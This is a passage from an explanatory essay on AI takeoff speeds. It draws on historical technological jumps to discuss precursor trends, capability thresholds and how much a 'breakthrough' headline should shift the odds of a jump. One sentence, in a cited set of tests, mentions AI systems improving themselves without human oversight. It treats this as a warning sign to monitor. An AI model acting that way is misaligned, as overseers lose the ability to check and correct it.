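Shah and colleagues want AI to do more of the safety work as it improves, so that progress that looks abrupt in calendar time will look more gradual relative to the preparation done. That could help inside an AI company, if safety research speeds up as much as the research that makes models more capable. It would help legislatures and courts much less, because they work at human speed.

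*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a slow takeoff is safer than a fast one, and that time during the takeoff is worth more than time before it. This is plausible because researchers can study systems much closer to the dangerous ones during takeoff, but the time helps only if people use it. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* tentatively suggests, from a few examples, that people examine a danger more carefully when it has a clear starting point, such as switching on a particle collider or setting off the first atomic bomb. If a risk grows slowly, researchers may take each small step without assessing where the steps lead.

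One remedy is to choose the starting point in advance. Google DeepMind sets levels of ability at which misuse could become dangerous, links those levels to test scores, and prepares safeguards based on forecasts of when its models will reach them. A public threshold like this could serve as the alarm that Yudkowsky says is missing, since people would have agreed beforehand on what it meant. It works only if the test measures the right ability and the company keeps its commitment when a model reaches the threshold.

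### What to watch

Historical jumps suggest four kinds of warning sign. Each would have helped in at least one case and misled observers in another.

Precursor trends are the most useful for estimating how large a jump might be. Before the First World War, aeroplanes were already fast enough to beat liners easily once they could cross the Atlantic. AI researchers can look for abilities that are improving but do not yet affect the headline score. If a model fails a task, they can run it on that task thousands of times to see whether it ever succeeds. A rise from one success in 100,000 attempts to one in 1,000 would be invisible on an ordinary test, but would suggest that reliable success was getting closer. Spending on computers and research is another precursor, especially if general ability depends on these inputs as smoothly as DeepMind assumes.

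However, it is easy to choose the wrong precursor. Contact prediction, for example, stalled between 2018 and 2020, just before AlphaFold 2's leap. Even the right precursor may give an inaccurate date. A forecast based on the V-2 rocket's altitude would have dated the first transatlantic missile about seven years too early.

One unmet requirement can hold back an otherwise strong method, as limited range held back aeroplanes. For AI agents, the missing requirement might be reliability over long tasks, access to tools, low cost or legal permission. Observers should ask what a model could do without that obstacle, and how quickly the obstacle is disappearing. Shah and colleagues are particularly concerned that someone outside the company that made a publicly available model might find a way to get much more out of it. Many users would then gain abilities that nobody had tested for safety.

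Removing an obstacle matters much less if the method it was blocking is no better than what people already use. Even with unlimited range, the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 would barely have been faster than ocean liners. Some obstacles also disappear gradually, so there is no clear moment when the method starts to work.

Small anomalies in a new class of method deserve more attention than their size suggests. The ceramic superconductor of 1986 was only 26 years ahead of trend, but a related compound was about 140 years ahead a year later. A new AI design can even look worse than older ones at first. In computer vision, the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, outperformed older networks only when researchers trained it on far more than ImageNet's roughly one million images.

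How fast a new method improves with scale is therefore more informative than its first score. Suppose an old method's error rate falls by 10 per cent with each tenfold increase in computing power. A new method starts with an error rate 25 per cent higher, but its rate falls by 20 per cent each time. It overtakes the old method after about an 80-fold increase, and after a 10,000-fold increase it makes 22 per cent fewer errors. Most anomalies don't lead to a larger jump, though. After niobium nitride's modest lead in 1941, superconductors had no larger jump for 45 years.

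Changes in growth rate are the easiest of these signs to measure. Mohammed AlQuraishi took account of the first AlphaFold's unusually large gain when he forecast protein scores, and the progress came two years earlier than he predicted. A forecast based on the older, slower trend would have been five years late.

A bend in a trend can also be a temporary recovery from a delay. The faster fall in pretraining loss in 2026 may be an example, if OpenAI was working through a backlog of improvements. With a short record, it is hard to distinguish a temporary recovery from a lasting change, and by the time there is enough data, much of the warning time may have passed.

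*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes five tests for whether AI has left the normal pattern of technological progress. They check whether simple scaling models still predict performance, whether systems improve themselves without human oversight, whether audits and incident reports still reduce harm, whether computing power, energy and data still limit progress, and whether society adapts within years. The tests of self-improvement and resource limits could give early warning because they track possible causes of a jump. The tests of harm and social adaptation detect trouble only after it has begun. The scaling models could fail before the harm begins, but that would serve as a warning only if somebody is making forecasts and checking them.

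### How much a headline should change the odds

For most people, the first sign of a possible jump is a headline announcing a breakthrough. Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how seriously to take it:

odds after the headline = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often real jumps get "breakthrough" headlines than other results do. Starting from AI Impacts' figure of 1.4 per cent, about 14 of every 1,000 new results are large robust jumps and 986 are not. Nobody has measured how often the press calls each kind a breakthrough, so the two scenarios below use assumed rates. In both, 60 per cent of real jumps get such a headline. In the first, 20 per cent of other results also get one, and in the second only 3 per cent do.

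| | Loose use of "breakthrough" | Strict use of "breakthrough" |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines about jumps, per 1,000 results | 8 | 8 |
| Headlines about other results, per 1,000 results | 197 | 30 |
| Likelihood ratio | 3 | 20 |
| Chance of a jump after a headline | 4% | 22% |
| Chance of a jump without a headline | 0.7% | 0.6% |

Even when journalists are strict, nearly four in five headlines are about something other than a large robust jump, because ordinary results are so common that the small share that gets reported outnumbers all the jumps. Journalists also have good reasons to report results that are not jumps, since a fusion gain above 1 or a computer's victory over a world champion is newsworthy whatever the trend behind it.

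It would be just as wrong to conclude from a headline that a result is hype and no jump has happened. In both versions, the headline raises the probability of a jump. The atomic bomb was front-page news, and it was a jump of thousands of years of progress at the previous rate. Most of the famous cases in this comparison were not large robust jumps, but they were chosen because they were famous, so they cannot show how often ordinary results make headlines.

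The absence of a headline is also weak evidence against a jump. It roughly halves the chance of one, but that chance was already small, and on these assumptions two in five real jumps get no headline. NIF's jump in August 2021 received less attention than the smaller advance that took its gain past 1.

Comparing a result with its past trend is more informative than relying on a headline. AI Impacts found 39 discontinuities worth at least a century of progress, 14 of which were robust. A result that appears to be at least 100 years ahead therefore has about a 36 per cent chance of being a large robust jump, before anyone checks whether the trend is clear. Raising the probability from 1.4 to 36 per cent implies a likelihood ratio of about 40, twice that of the strict headline.
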